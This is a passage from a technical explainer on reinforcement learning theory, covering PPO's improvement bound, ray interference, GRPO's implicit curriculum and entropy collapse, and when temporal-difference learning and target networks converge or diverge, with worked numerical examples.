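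$$J(w) \ge L(w,u) - \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D(u,w),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $D$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.) A policy that maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse, provided the advantages are exact. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to language models.

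At $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee requires a penalty of 19,800 times $A_{\max}$ for each unit of divergence, which would make the steps tiny. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) instead maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average divergence. This allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8 doesn't improve the surrogate any further. Changes that make the surrogate worse still count in full. For the robot at 0.4, the clipped surrogate peaks at 0.48, where the true return is 0.2496, almost the maximum.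 PPO takes several passes of gradient steps on one batch, then collects new data and builds the next surrogate.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was $-0.39$, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Versions with a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. But *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping doesn't define a formal trust region. Clipping removes the incentive to push one action's probability further, but updates from other samples can still change that probability through the shared parameters.

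Even on a fixed return surface, the best action in one state can change as the policy improves elsewhere. Suppose the robot can tell its positions apart and earns 0.5 for stopping at the first. Stepping forward is then the worse choice until it stops at the second position more than half the time. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that policy gradients are slow to reverse a preference the policy has already learned. In a case with one state and two actions, undoing $n$ updates takes more than $n$ updates in the opposite direction. An update that treats the currently best action as a label needs far fewer, at most 55 to undo 1,000 with a learning rate of 0.1. This update can lower the return, so they also propose a modified version that doesn't.

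### Why agents learn one skill at a time

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study a problem with two contexts and two actions. The reward is 1 if the action matches the context. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the agent's success rates in the two contexts. Each context has its own parameter, but they also share one that favours the first action over the second, so it helps in one context and hurts in the other. Write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. With very small steps and no sampling noise, gradient ascent on the total return gives

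$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2),$$

and the same equation with the labels swapped for $J_2$. If the success rates start at 0.1 and 0.3, the first falls at a rate of 0.003 while the second rises at 0.069. The better skill improves at the expense of the other. Once the agent has mastered it, $g_2$ is zero and the weaker skill can recover, but only slowly, because its rate of improvement is proportional to $J_1^2$ when $J_1$ is small. The total return therefore rises, stays nearly flat, and rises again.

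This pattern, which Schaul and colleagues call ray interference, has two conditions:

- *Negative interference.* An update that improves one skill makes another worse, usually because they share parameters.
- *Coupling between performance and learning.* An agent that is bad at a skill produces little useful data about it.

Coupling has a large effect. With the other skill mastered, reinforcement learning takes about 54 units of time in this model to raise a success rate from 0.01 to 0.5. Supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, takes about 2.8. Starting from 0.001, the times are about 506 and 4. If the skills have separate parameters, a rare skill still starts slowly, but progress on the other skill no longer lowers its success rate.

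The plateaus can occur on a fixed return surface. The expected update is the gradient of the total return, and the plateaus lie near saddle points of that surface, where the agent has mastered one skill but almost never succeeds at the other. Supervised learning on the same problem descends a different surface, which has no such saddles.

When agents in these simulations began with low success rates, about 20% of the on-policy runs crossed a very flat plateau. With eight competing skills, most runs learned the later skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. If the agent chooses a tenth of its actions at random, the coupling weakens, because the agent then sometimes produces successful examples of a skill its policy almost never uses.

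The exact solution covers only this small problem, which has no sequences of decisions and no random rewards. Schaul and colleagues suggest that interfering skills explain plateaus in Atari games, but don't demonstrate this, and note that plateaus don't occur in many complex reinforcement-learning tasks. Some supervised networks also learn in stages. To check a suspected case, Schaul and colleagues propose training on a fixed set of data or giving each skill its own network. If the plateaus disappear, ray interference is a likely cause.

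### An update that follows no surface

A fixed return surface is useful only if the update follows its gradient. To follow the gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode, the update at step $t$ needs a factor of $\gamma^t$, because later rewards count for less. Most implementations discount the rewards that follow each action but leave out $\gamma^t$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omit it, and that only one of the eight papers introducing them mentions the omission.

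They prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Take the corridor again, but let the robot tell its positions apart. Let $p$ be its probability of stepping forward at the first position and $q$ its probability of stopping at the second, and let separate parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ control them. The two components of the update are

$$\gamma\,q\,\frac{dp}{d\theta_1} \quad\text{and}\quad p\,\frac{dq}{d\theta_2}.$$

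The correct second component also has a factor of $\gamma$. Without it, one cross-derivative is $\gamma$ times the other, so the update fails the symmetry test from the previous section whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. With no discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the cross-derivatives are equal.

In another of their examples, learning converges to the worst possible policy. An agent uses the same parameter to choose its action in every state. Action A earns 1 in the first state, loses 2 in the second, and leads to a later reward of 100. Action B earns the same amounts with opposite signs. A is better for both the first reward and the total return. With $\gamma = 0$, however, the update in each state depends only on the immediate reward. This favours A in the first state, but favours B twice as strongly in the second. Every expected update therefore favours B, and the total return approaches $-99$.

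A discount of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for discounts of 0.99 and above if the episodes are long enough. Their theorem covers expected on-policy updates with exact values. The surrogate that PPO or TRPO optimises on one fixed batch does have a gradient, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't show that typical tasks behave like the counterexample, and methods without the outer factor often work well.

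*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives a partial explanation. The usual update differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, so the error is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, although the constant can be large. If $\gamma$ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, the method regains the standard guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.

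### How a language model sets its own curriculum

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model samples several answers to each prompt. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the prompt gives no reward signal.

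With $G$ independent samples and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight samples, this is about 0.08 at a success rate of 0.01, 0.57 at 0.1, 0.99 at 0.5, and 0.08 again at 0.99. A hard prompt therefore contributes rarely at first, often as the model improves, and rarely again once the model has nearly mastered it. The model's skill determines which prompts it learns from, so nobody has to schedule this.

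This curriculum doesn't require a moving surface either. With fresh samples, and ignoring clipping, penalties and differences in answer length, the average GRPO update from one prompt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Correct answers push along $\nabla p/p$ and wrong ones, with negative advantages, along $\nabla p/(1-p)$, and adding the two gives this formula. The factor in front of $\nabla p$ depends only on $p$, so the update is the gradient of some fixed, increasing function of the success rate. What changes is the slope at the model's current position. If one parameter sets the log-odds of success, its average update is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$, which for eight samples is about 0.46 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.026 at 0.01. As in ray interference, the model learns slowly where it rarely succeeds.

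*Dynamic sampling*, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The reward contributes nothing to the update from those groups, so under the assumptions above, replacing them makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The share of discarded prompts grows during training as the model masters more of them, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that it levels off, because some prompts still give mixed results.

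Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail can still affect the model through other terms in the objective. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a small model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on these problems, the reward signal vanished, and a penalty for moving away from the original model dominated the update.

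Filtering also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate the answers before anyone can discard them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate beforehand and keeps the prompts with intermediate rates. *ReNCE* (2026) reports a significant gain from keeping only prompts on which at least half the answers were wrong, compared with removing just the unanimous ones. This changes how much a prompt counts at a given success rate. The same method permanently removes prompts once the model gets more than 80% of the answers right. That removal depends on the history of the run, so it does change the objective.

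A shortage of mixed groups doesn't fully explain why some prompts are hard to learn. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used eight samples per prompt, slow-improving prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 prompts studied contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't cause their slow improvement, since it scaled their updates up by about 17% more than those of easy prompts.

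### Why does the model stop exploring?

A policy's entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over its possible actions. For a language model, these actions are the next tokens (words or pieces of words). Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. If the common answer is correct, training makes it more common and entropy falls. If the rare answer is correct, entropy rises until the two are equally likely, then falls. The direction depends on whether the likelier actions also tend to be the better ones, as measured by the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage.

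*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested a covariance formula for the change in entropy on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the change in 42 pairs, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that the clipping threshold, the reuse of older samples and the diversity of the training data all affect it.

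Lower entropy often accompanies better performance, at least for a while. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted the relation $R = -a e^{H} + b$ in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, where $R$ is performance and $H$ is entropy. If the relation held down to zero entropy, performance could not exceed $b-a$. The fit alone doesn't show that this limit is unavoidable.

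A policy can also concentrate on wrong answers. If a prompt's success rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the chance that a group of eight samples contains both right and wrong answers falls from 0.57 to 0.008, and the reward signal almost disappears. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. This single run illustrates the feedback loop but doesn't show how common it is.

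Methods that slow the loss of entropy can help. Cui and colleagues do this by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. In the *Recipe* page of the documentation for verl, a training library, they report average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion.

### When the return surface does move

The return surface moves if the environment changes. Suppose the corridor becomes longer, so the robot must step forward twice before stopping. Its return is then $p^2(1-p)$, and the best probability of stepping forward moves from ½ to ⅔. This movement counts as outside drift if the corridor would have become longer whatever the robot did.

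Other learning agents also move the landscape. In a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, the best choice depends on which side the opponent favours. If the opponent also learns, responding to the first player, each of its updates changes the first player's return surface. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TRPO's guarantee of steady improvement was designed for a single agent. The guarantee assumes that the rest of the environment stays the same.

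In a third case, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an answer. While developers keep the reward model fixed, the language model climbs a fixed surface, even if high scores stop matching what people want. Retraining the reward model changes the surface because the same answers then receive different scores. If developers retrain it on judgements of the language model's latest answers, the language model has helped to move its own return surface, and training may settle at a stable point that isn't the best available policy.

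## Is temporal-difference learning descent on any surface?

The advantages used in policy-gradient methods depend on a value function, which the agent usually has to estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates it using targets that contain the learner's own predictions, so the landscape moves even when the policy, the environment and the data stay fixed. TD usually isn't descending any single surface, yet it often converges. It can also diverge while descending a fixed surface if that surface has no bottom.

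### One step of TD(0)

The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right].$$

A learner's estimate $v(s;w)$ generally doesn't satisfy it. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the mismatch is the TD error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma v(s';w) - v(s;w).$$

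TD(0), the version that looks one step ahead, changes the parameters to reduce this error by moving the prediction at $s$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla v(s;w).$$

Suppose the learner keeps a table with a separate number for each state. It predicts 4 for the current state and 5 for the next, receives a reward of 1, and uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the error is 1.5 and the prediction for the current state rises from 4 to 4.15.

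This looks like gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$, but the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ has another term, because $w$ also appears in the target. A full gradient step would be

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\big(\nabla v(s;w) - \gamma\nabla v(s';w)\big).$$

In the example, it would also lower the prediction for the next state from 5 to 4.865. TD(0) does not change that prediction. It differentiates the current state's prediction but treats the target as a constant, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method.

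The average TD step is therefore a gradient step on $H(w,u)$, with $u$ reset to $w$ after every step. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described TD this way in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). They didn't consider it true steepest descent, because the error function changes at every step.

### When the moving surfaces add up to a fixed one

The moving surfaces could still hide a fixed one, as the seller's did with a single product. The symmetry test can settle this. With a table, let $w_i$ be the predicted value of state $i$, $d_i$ the share of time the chain of states spends there, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. The gradient that TD uses is, on average,

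$$G_i = d_i\Big(w_i - R_i - \gamma\sum_j P_{ij}w_j\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the expected reward. For two different states, $\partial G_i/\partial w_j$ is $-\gamma d_iP_{ij}$ and $\partial G_j/\partial w_i$ is $-\gamma d_jP_{ji}$. They are equal when the chain moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. A chain with this property for every pair of states is reversible, because a recording of it would look statistically the same played backwards. A random walk along a corridor is reversible, even if it favours one direction.

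Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that for a reversible chain, the average on-policy TD step is exactly a gradient step on a fixed surface. Let $e(s)$ be the error in the predicted value of $s$. The surface is

$$F(w) = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_{s,s'} d(s)P(s'|s)\,\big(e(s')-e(s)\big)^2.$$

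The first term penalises errors in the values, and the second penalises errors in the differences in value between each state and its successors. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the second term dominates. The learner can't calculate $F$ because it doesn't know the true values, but its average step follows the gradient of $F$.

This also holds for neural networks, since the proof requires only that the predictions vary smoothly with the parameters. Some terms in the gradient of $F$ pair the slope at a state with the error at its successor, and others pair it with the error at its predecessor. TD includes only the first kind. In a reversible chain, moves in both directions are equally common, so the first kind is enough.

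Ollivier acknowledges that reversibility is a strong condition. It implies that every move can be undone, and whether it holds depends on the environment as well as the policy. It suits navigation problems in which the agent chooses freely among neighbouring places.

The simplest failure is a cycle of three states, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with no rewards. The chain spends a third of its time in each state. Here $\partial G_1/\partial w_2 = -\gamma/3$, but $\partial G_2/\partial w_1 = 0$ because state 2 never leads directly to state 1. The two derivatives differ, so $G$ is not the gradient of any fixed surface. Asadi and colleagues cite a general result that no function of $w$ alone can have the TD update as its gradient. This holds as a rule, but reversible chains are exceptions.

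### Why it converges anyway

TD still finds the right values on the three-state cycle, spiralling in towards zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a much more general result for linear predictions, in which $v(s;w)$ is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and $w$ contains the weights. If the features are not redundant, the learning rate falls suitably, and the states come from following the chain itself, TD converges with probability one. (They also cover infinitely many states, under extra conditions.)

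Their argument compares two sets of predictions that differ by $f(s)$. The corresponding targets differ by $\gamma$ times the average of $f$ over the next states. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and one step of the chain leaves the proportion of time in each state unchanged. The mean squared difference between the targets, weighted by those proportions, is therefore at most $\gamma^2$ times that between the predictions. A least-squares fit of the features to the targets, with the same weighting, can't increase this difference. Repeatedly retraining to convergence on each new set of targets therefore leads to a single stable point, $w^*$. The average TD step always has a positive component towards $w^*$.

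The stable point may not be the best fit to the true values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that its error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features allow, a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In a footnote, they credit a colleague with a sharper bound, which lowers the factor to about 7.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, give a more geometric explanation. With linear predictions, the average TD step is $-B(w-w^*)$ for some matrix $B$. Write $A$ for its symmetric part, $\tfrac{1}{2}(B+B^\top)$. The remaining part of $B$ only moves the learner sideways, at right angles to the line from $w^*$. The TD step therefore has the same component towards $w^*$ as a gradient step on the bowl

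$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top A\,(w-w^*).$$

They call the TD update a splitting of this bowl's gradient. The bowl has the same shape as the surface TD would descend if the chain ran backwards half the time.

Suppose the predictions on the three-state cycle are $(1,0,0)$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The TD step is proportional to $(-1, 0, 0.9)$. It lowers the first prediction and raises the third, because state 3 leads to state 1. The gradient step on the bowl is proportional to $(-1, 0.45, 0.45)$, which raises both neighbours equally. The correct predictions are $(0,0,0)$, which lie along the first axis from the current ones, and both steps move equally far in that direction. The learner approaches its stable point indirectly, as the seller of two products does.

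Nonlinear predictions can break this guarantee. In an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, three states have no costs, and a single parameter determines all three predictions. As the parameter grows, the predictions trace an expanding spiral around the true values. The targets are always a shrunken and rotated copy of the current predictions. They are closer to the true values, but the point on the spiral nearest to them is further out than the current predictions, so the learner moves outward along the spiral forever. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can fail in the same way. The chain can't be reversible, because on a reversible chain the learner would descend $F$, which would keep the errors bounded.

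These results also assume a fixed policy. If the agent changes its policy in response to its value estimates, the values it is trying to learn change too. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* shows that two popular algorithms of this kind may oscillate, but their weights stay within a bounded region.

### A target that runs away

The standard divergence example has two states with one feature. The predicted values are $w$ and $2w$, the first state leads to the second, and there is no reward. The true values are zero, which $w=0$ represents exactly. Suppose the learner updates only at the first state. The target is $2\gamma w$, and each step gives

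$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma-1)\big)\,w.$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds ½, $w$ grows without limit. With $w=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first target is 19.8 and $w$ moves to 10.98. The target then becomes about 21.7, which is further from $w$ than before. After 100 steps, $w$ is about 115,000.

Each snapshot is a bowl, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2\gamma u)^2$, with its bottom at $2\gamma u$. When the learner moves by one unit, the bottom moves by $2\gamma$ units, so the distance between them shrinks if $\gamma<\tfrac{1}{2}$ and grows if $\gamma>\tfrac{1}{2}$. Asadi and colleagues describe this as a contest between a target force, here $2\gamma$, and an optimisation force, here 1. This is the seller's problem with the response $b$ equal to $2\gamma$ and no fixed part in the price.

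This differs from rate-induced tipping, where a slower change would let the learner keep up. Here the target's speed is proportional to the learner's, so cutting the learning rate to 0.01 makes the growth about ten times slower but doesn't stop it.

The update descends a fixed surface, as any update with one parameter does. The surface is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\gamma)w^2$, which becomes an upside-down bowl once $\gamma$ exceeds ½, so descending it makes $w$ diverge. The three-state cycle converges even though it has no surface, so whether TD has a surface is a separate question from whether it converges.

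Updates at the second state can make the learner converge. Asadi and colleagues let the chain stay in that state with some probability and otherwise end, with a value of zero. If it stays 90% of the time and $\gamma=0.99$, an update there pulls $w$ towards zero, and the learner converges if fewer than about 31% of its updates are at the first state. A learner that follows the chain from the start visits the second state ten times on average for each visit to the first, so only about 9% of its updates are at the first state and it converges. A learner that updates both states equally often diverges. Off-policy data doesn't always cause divergence, though, because a learner that updated only at the second state would also converge.

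### Baird's counterexample

The w and 2w example is unusual because the learner never updates one of the states. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a counterexample with the same failure even though the learner updates every state. The usual modern version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The predictions are $2w_i + w_8$ for each of the first six states and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, using data from another policy that visits all seven equally often.

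Suppose the discount is 0.99, the seventh weight starts at 10 and the others start at 1. The first six predictions are 3, the seventh is 12, and the target for every state is 11.88. Updates at the first six states raise $w_8$, which also enters the seventh state's prediction, with twice the coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.01, one average step raises the first six predictions by about 0.127 and their target by about 0.150.

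The gap widens, and the weights eventually diverge even though a perfect solution exists. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on the standard textbook, points out that the example is unstable at any positive learning rate, even with exact average updates, so noise isn't the cause. The notes add that updating states as often as the evaluated policy visits them restores convergence.

Both examples combine three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

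- *Bootstrapping.* The targets contain the learner's own predictions. If the learner waited for the full return instead, the target in the w and 2w example would always be zero.
- *Function approximation.* States share parameters. With a table, an update at the first state would leave the second state's prediction alone, and the target would stay still.
- *Off-policy data.* The learner updates states in different proportions from those in which the evaluated policy visits them.

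Their combination makes divergence possible but not certain. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that for any fixed way of sampling two or more states, there is a chain and a set of linear features for which TD(0) diverges when the discount is close enough to 1. Yet Asadi and colleagues note that divergence is rare in practice, even with complicated networks. One reason may be that the ingredients can each be stronger or weaker, as Hanna explains in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A target with several real rewards before the predicted value bootstraps less, a larger network generalises less indiscriminately between states, and developers can choose which past experience to sample.

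How far off-policy the data can safely be has a partial answer in Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*. For each pair of neighbouring states, they compare the probability of moving one way with that of moving back. If this ratio differs by at most a factor $c$ between the chain that supplies the data and the chain under evaluation, and both are reversible, linear TD(0) converges whenever

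$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two ratios can differ by up to 22%, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ they can differ by only about 2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TD may converge even when the condition is far from met. The condition doesn't cover the w and 2w example, where the chain can't return from the second state to the first.

### Methods that do descend a fixed surface

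Baird's remedy was to include the missing part of the gradient. The residual-gradient method descends

$$H(w,w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s d(s)\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma v(s';w)\right] - v(s;w)\Big)^2,$$

the mean squared mismatch in the Bellman equation. This is the diagonal slice that performative prediction calls the performative risk. In the w and 2w example with updates at the first state, each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is about 0.904, so the learner converges.

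One drawback is that each update needs two independent samples of the next state. The gradient is a product of two averages over next states, and using one sample for both gives a biased estimate. Suppose state A leads with equal chance to B, which gives a reward of 1, or to C, which gives 0, with no discounting. The true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0. They satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, but the move from A is random, so the squared TD errors still add up to ¼ per episode. Predicting ½, ¾ and ¼ reduces the sum to ⅛, so a learner that uses one sample settles on those wrong values.

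Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, consider double sampling hardly practical in most real applications. A simulator can return to A and draw another next state, but a robot usually can't. (If each state has only one possible successor, a single sample is enough.)

The residual-gradient method can also be slow. If all three predictions in the cycle are too high by the same amount, TD reduces this error at a rate proportional to $1-\gamma$, while the residual-gradient method reduces it at a rate proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and the same learning rate, the residual-gradient method is 100 times slower. Its solution also generally differs from TD's when the features can't represent the true values.

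Gradient-TD methods aim for TD's own stable point. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which is the part of the mismatch that the features could represent. With linear predictions this error is zero at the stable point, so the surface is a bowl with its bottom there, even if ordinary TD would move away from it. Its gradient also contains a product of averages, but the learner can estimate one of them with a second set of weights, $h$. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the current and next states, one version updates

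$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,(\delta - \phi^\top h)\,\phi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')\,(\phi^\top h).$$

The first update trains $h$ to predict the TD error from the features. The second uses that prediction to move $w$, and needs only one sample of the next state. The average step in $w$ follows the true gradient only when $h$ is accurate. Until then, the pair moves on a fixed surface over $w$ and $h$, going downhill in $w$ and uphill in $h$.

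The method needs a second set of weights and a second learning rate, $\beta$, which must be tuned. Extending it to neural networks adds terms with second derivatives. Ollivier objects that the extended method may stop at a local minimum whose meaning is unclear.

Overmars and colleagues also review two remedies that don't rely on descending such a surface. Least-squares TD solves for the stable point directly, but its computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters, so with 1,000 features each step takes roughly a million operations. Importance sampling reweights the updates to imitate on-policy data, but a few very large weights can make the result noisy. Ordinary TD is simple, needs little computation and often works well, so Lee and He study a smaller change, which keeps the semi-gradient and delays the target.

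## What do target networks do about a target that moves?

A target network is a delayed copy of the learner's parameters that supplies the predictions in bootstrapped targets. In the notation $H(w,u)$, ordinary TD copies $w$ into $u$ after every step. A learner with a target network holds $u$ still for a while or moves it slowly, so it has time to descend each surface before it moves. But the delay doesn't change where each surface has its minimum, so a learner that diverges because the minima keep moving farther away will still diverge.

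### Copying and averaging

Lee and He credit the 2015 version of the Atari agent, known as DQN (deep Q-network), with the first target network. DQN learns the values of actions by Q-learning, whose target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';u).$$

Every $K$ steps, the learner copies $w$ into $u$. Between copies, the targets depend on a fixed $u$, so the learner does ordinary regression on a snapshot landscape. These regression steps are the inner iteration, and the outer iteration runs from one copy to the next. With $K=1$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as $K$ grows it approaches full retraining on each new set of targets.

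The other common method is slow averaging, also called a soft update:

$$u \leftarrow u + \tau(w-u).$$

Here $u$ follows a moving point, $w$, so the lag formula for a bowl applies. If $w$ moves steadily, $u$ settles about $1/\tau$ steps behind. At $\tau = 0.005$, the targets come from parameters about 200 steps old.

### Two forces

Asadi and colleagues treat the outer iteration as repeatedly minimising $H(w,u)$ over $w$. The target force, $F_u$, bounds how much the gradient in $w$ changes per unit change in $u$. The optimisation force, $F_w$, is the smallest curvature of $H$ in $w$. If $F_u/F_w$ is below 1, each exact minimisation brings the learner closer to a stable point, as with retraining in performative prediction.

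Asadi and colleagues prove that the condition $F_u < F_w$ is also enough when the learner takes only $K$ gradient steps per copy. Let $\eta = F_u/F_w$, let $\kappa$ be the smallest curvature divided by the largest, and set the learning rate to one over the largest curvature. Each copy then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\sigma_K$, where

$$\sigma_K^2 = \eta^2 + (1-\eta^2)(1-\kappa)^K.$$

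Lee and He's earlier analysis treated each unfinished descent as an error, so it could only show that the learner ends up near the stable point. This newer analysis shows that the learner converges exactly to that point, even at $K=1$.

So when the condition holds, the learner doesn't need a target network to converge, and a long delay weakens the guarantee. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, 1,000 gradient steps leave at most 39% of the initial distance if the learner copies at every step. The figure is 53% if it copies every 100 steps and 90% if it copies only at the end. (These are upper bounds, so a real learner might rank the periods differently.)

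The proof assumes exact average gradients and positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. A squared penalty on the parameters can supply the curvature if the rest of the loss is convex. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since some learners converge without meeting it.

### Freezing the target in the w and 2w example

In the example where the predictions are $w$ and $2w$ and the learner updates only at the first state, the target force is $2\gamma$ and the optimisation force is 1. If the learner solves each frozen problem exactly, every copy therefore multiplies $w$ by $2\gamma$, which is 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With $K$ steps at learning rate $\alpha$, the factor per copy is

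$$1 + (2\gamma-1)\left(1-(1-\alpha)^K\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives:

| Steps between copies | Growth per copy | Growth over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 10 | 1.52 | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 100 | 1.80 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.8 |

Freezing the target between updates greatly slows the divergence, but no freezing period stops it. Slow averaging doesn't stop it either. With $\tau = 0.005$, $w$ eventually grows by about 0.37% per step instead of 8%, and it keeps growing for every positive $\tau$ as long as $\gamma$ exceeds ½. In a short enough training run, either method can appear to have stopped the divergence.

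Freezing the target can even cause divergence. Suppose the second prediction is $-2w$ instead of $2w$. The target is now $-1.8w$, and each ordinary TD step multiplies $w$ by 0.72, so the learner converges quickly. But fully solving each frozen problem multiplies $w$ by $-1.8$. The learner still converges if it copies its weights to the target network at least every 11 steps. If it copies them less often, $w$ swings between positive and negative values that grow in size.

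Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves a general version for Q-learning with linear predictions. Ordinary Q-learning and exact retraining have the same stable points, but either can converge while the other diverges. If exact retraining is stable, learning converges with any sufficiently long copy period, and also with slow averaging if $\tau$ is small enough. Intermediate periods need not behave like either extreme. In Q-learning, the best next action can change from one copy to the next, which changes how errors in $u$ affect the target. Lee therefore requires errors to shrink under every possible sequence of these choices. A learner that fails this worst-case condition may still converge.

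### When a target network does cure divergence

Baird's counterexample has a different problem. Ordinary TD diverges on it because the target moves after every step, when the fit has barely begun. With frozen targets, the fit can be exact, because the features are linearly independent and the seven predictions can therefore take any seven values. The first exact fit makes every prediction equal to $\gamma$ times the old prediction for the seventh state. Each later fit multiplies all of them by $\gamma$ again, so they shrink to zero.

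Fellows, Smith and Whiteson tested this in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023), using a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99. The parameters diverged when the learner copied them to the target network every step, and diverged more slowly when it copied them every 5 or 10 steps. They converged when the copies were at least 500 steps apart.

Their theory explains this by treating each update with a target network as a mixture of an ordinary TD step and an exact fit. A longer period shifts the mixture towards the exact fit. They prove that a finite period can be long enough to make the outer iteration converge where ordinary TD fails, under these assumptions:

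- The exact outer iteration brings the learner closer to the stable point from anywhere in some region around it.
- In that region, the frozen surfaces have positive curvature in every direction, and the learning rate is small enough for stable descent.
- The samples are independent, their variance is bounded, and the updates change at a limited rate with the parameters.
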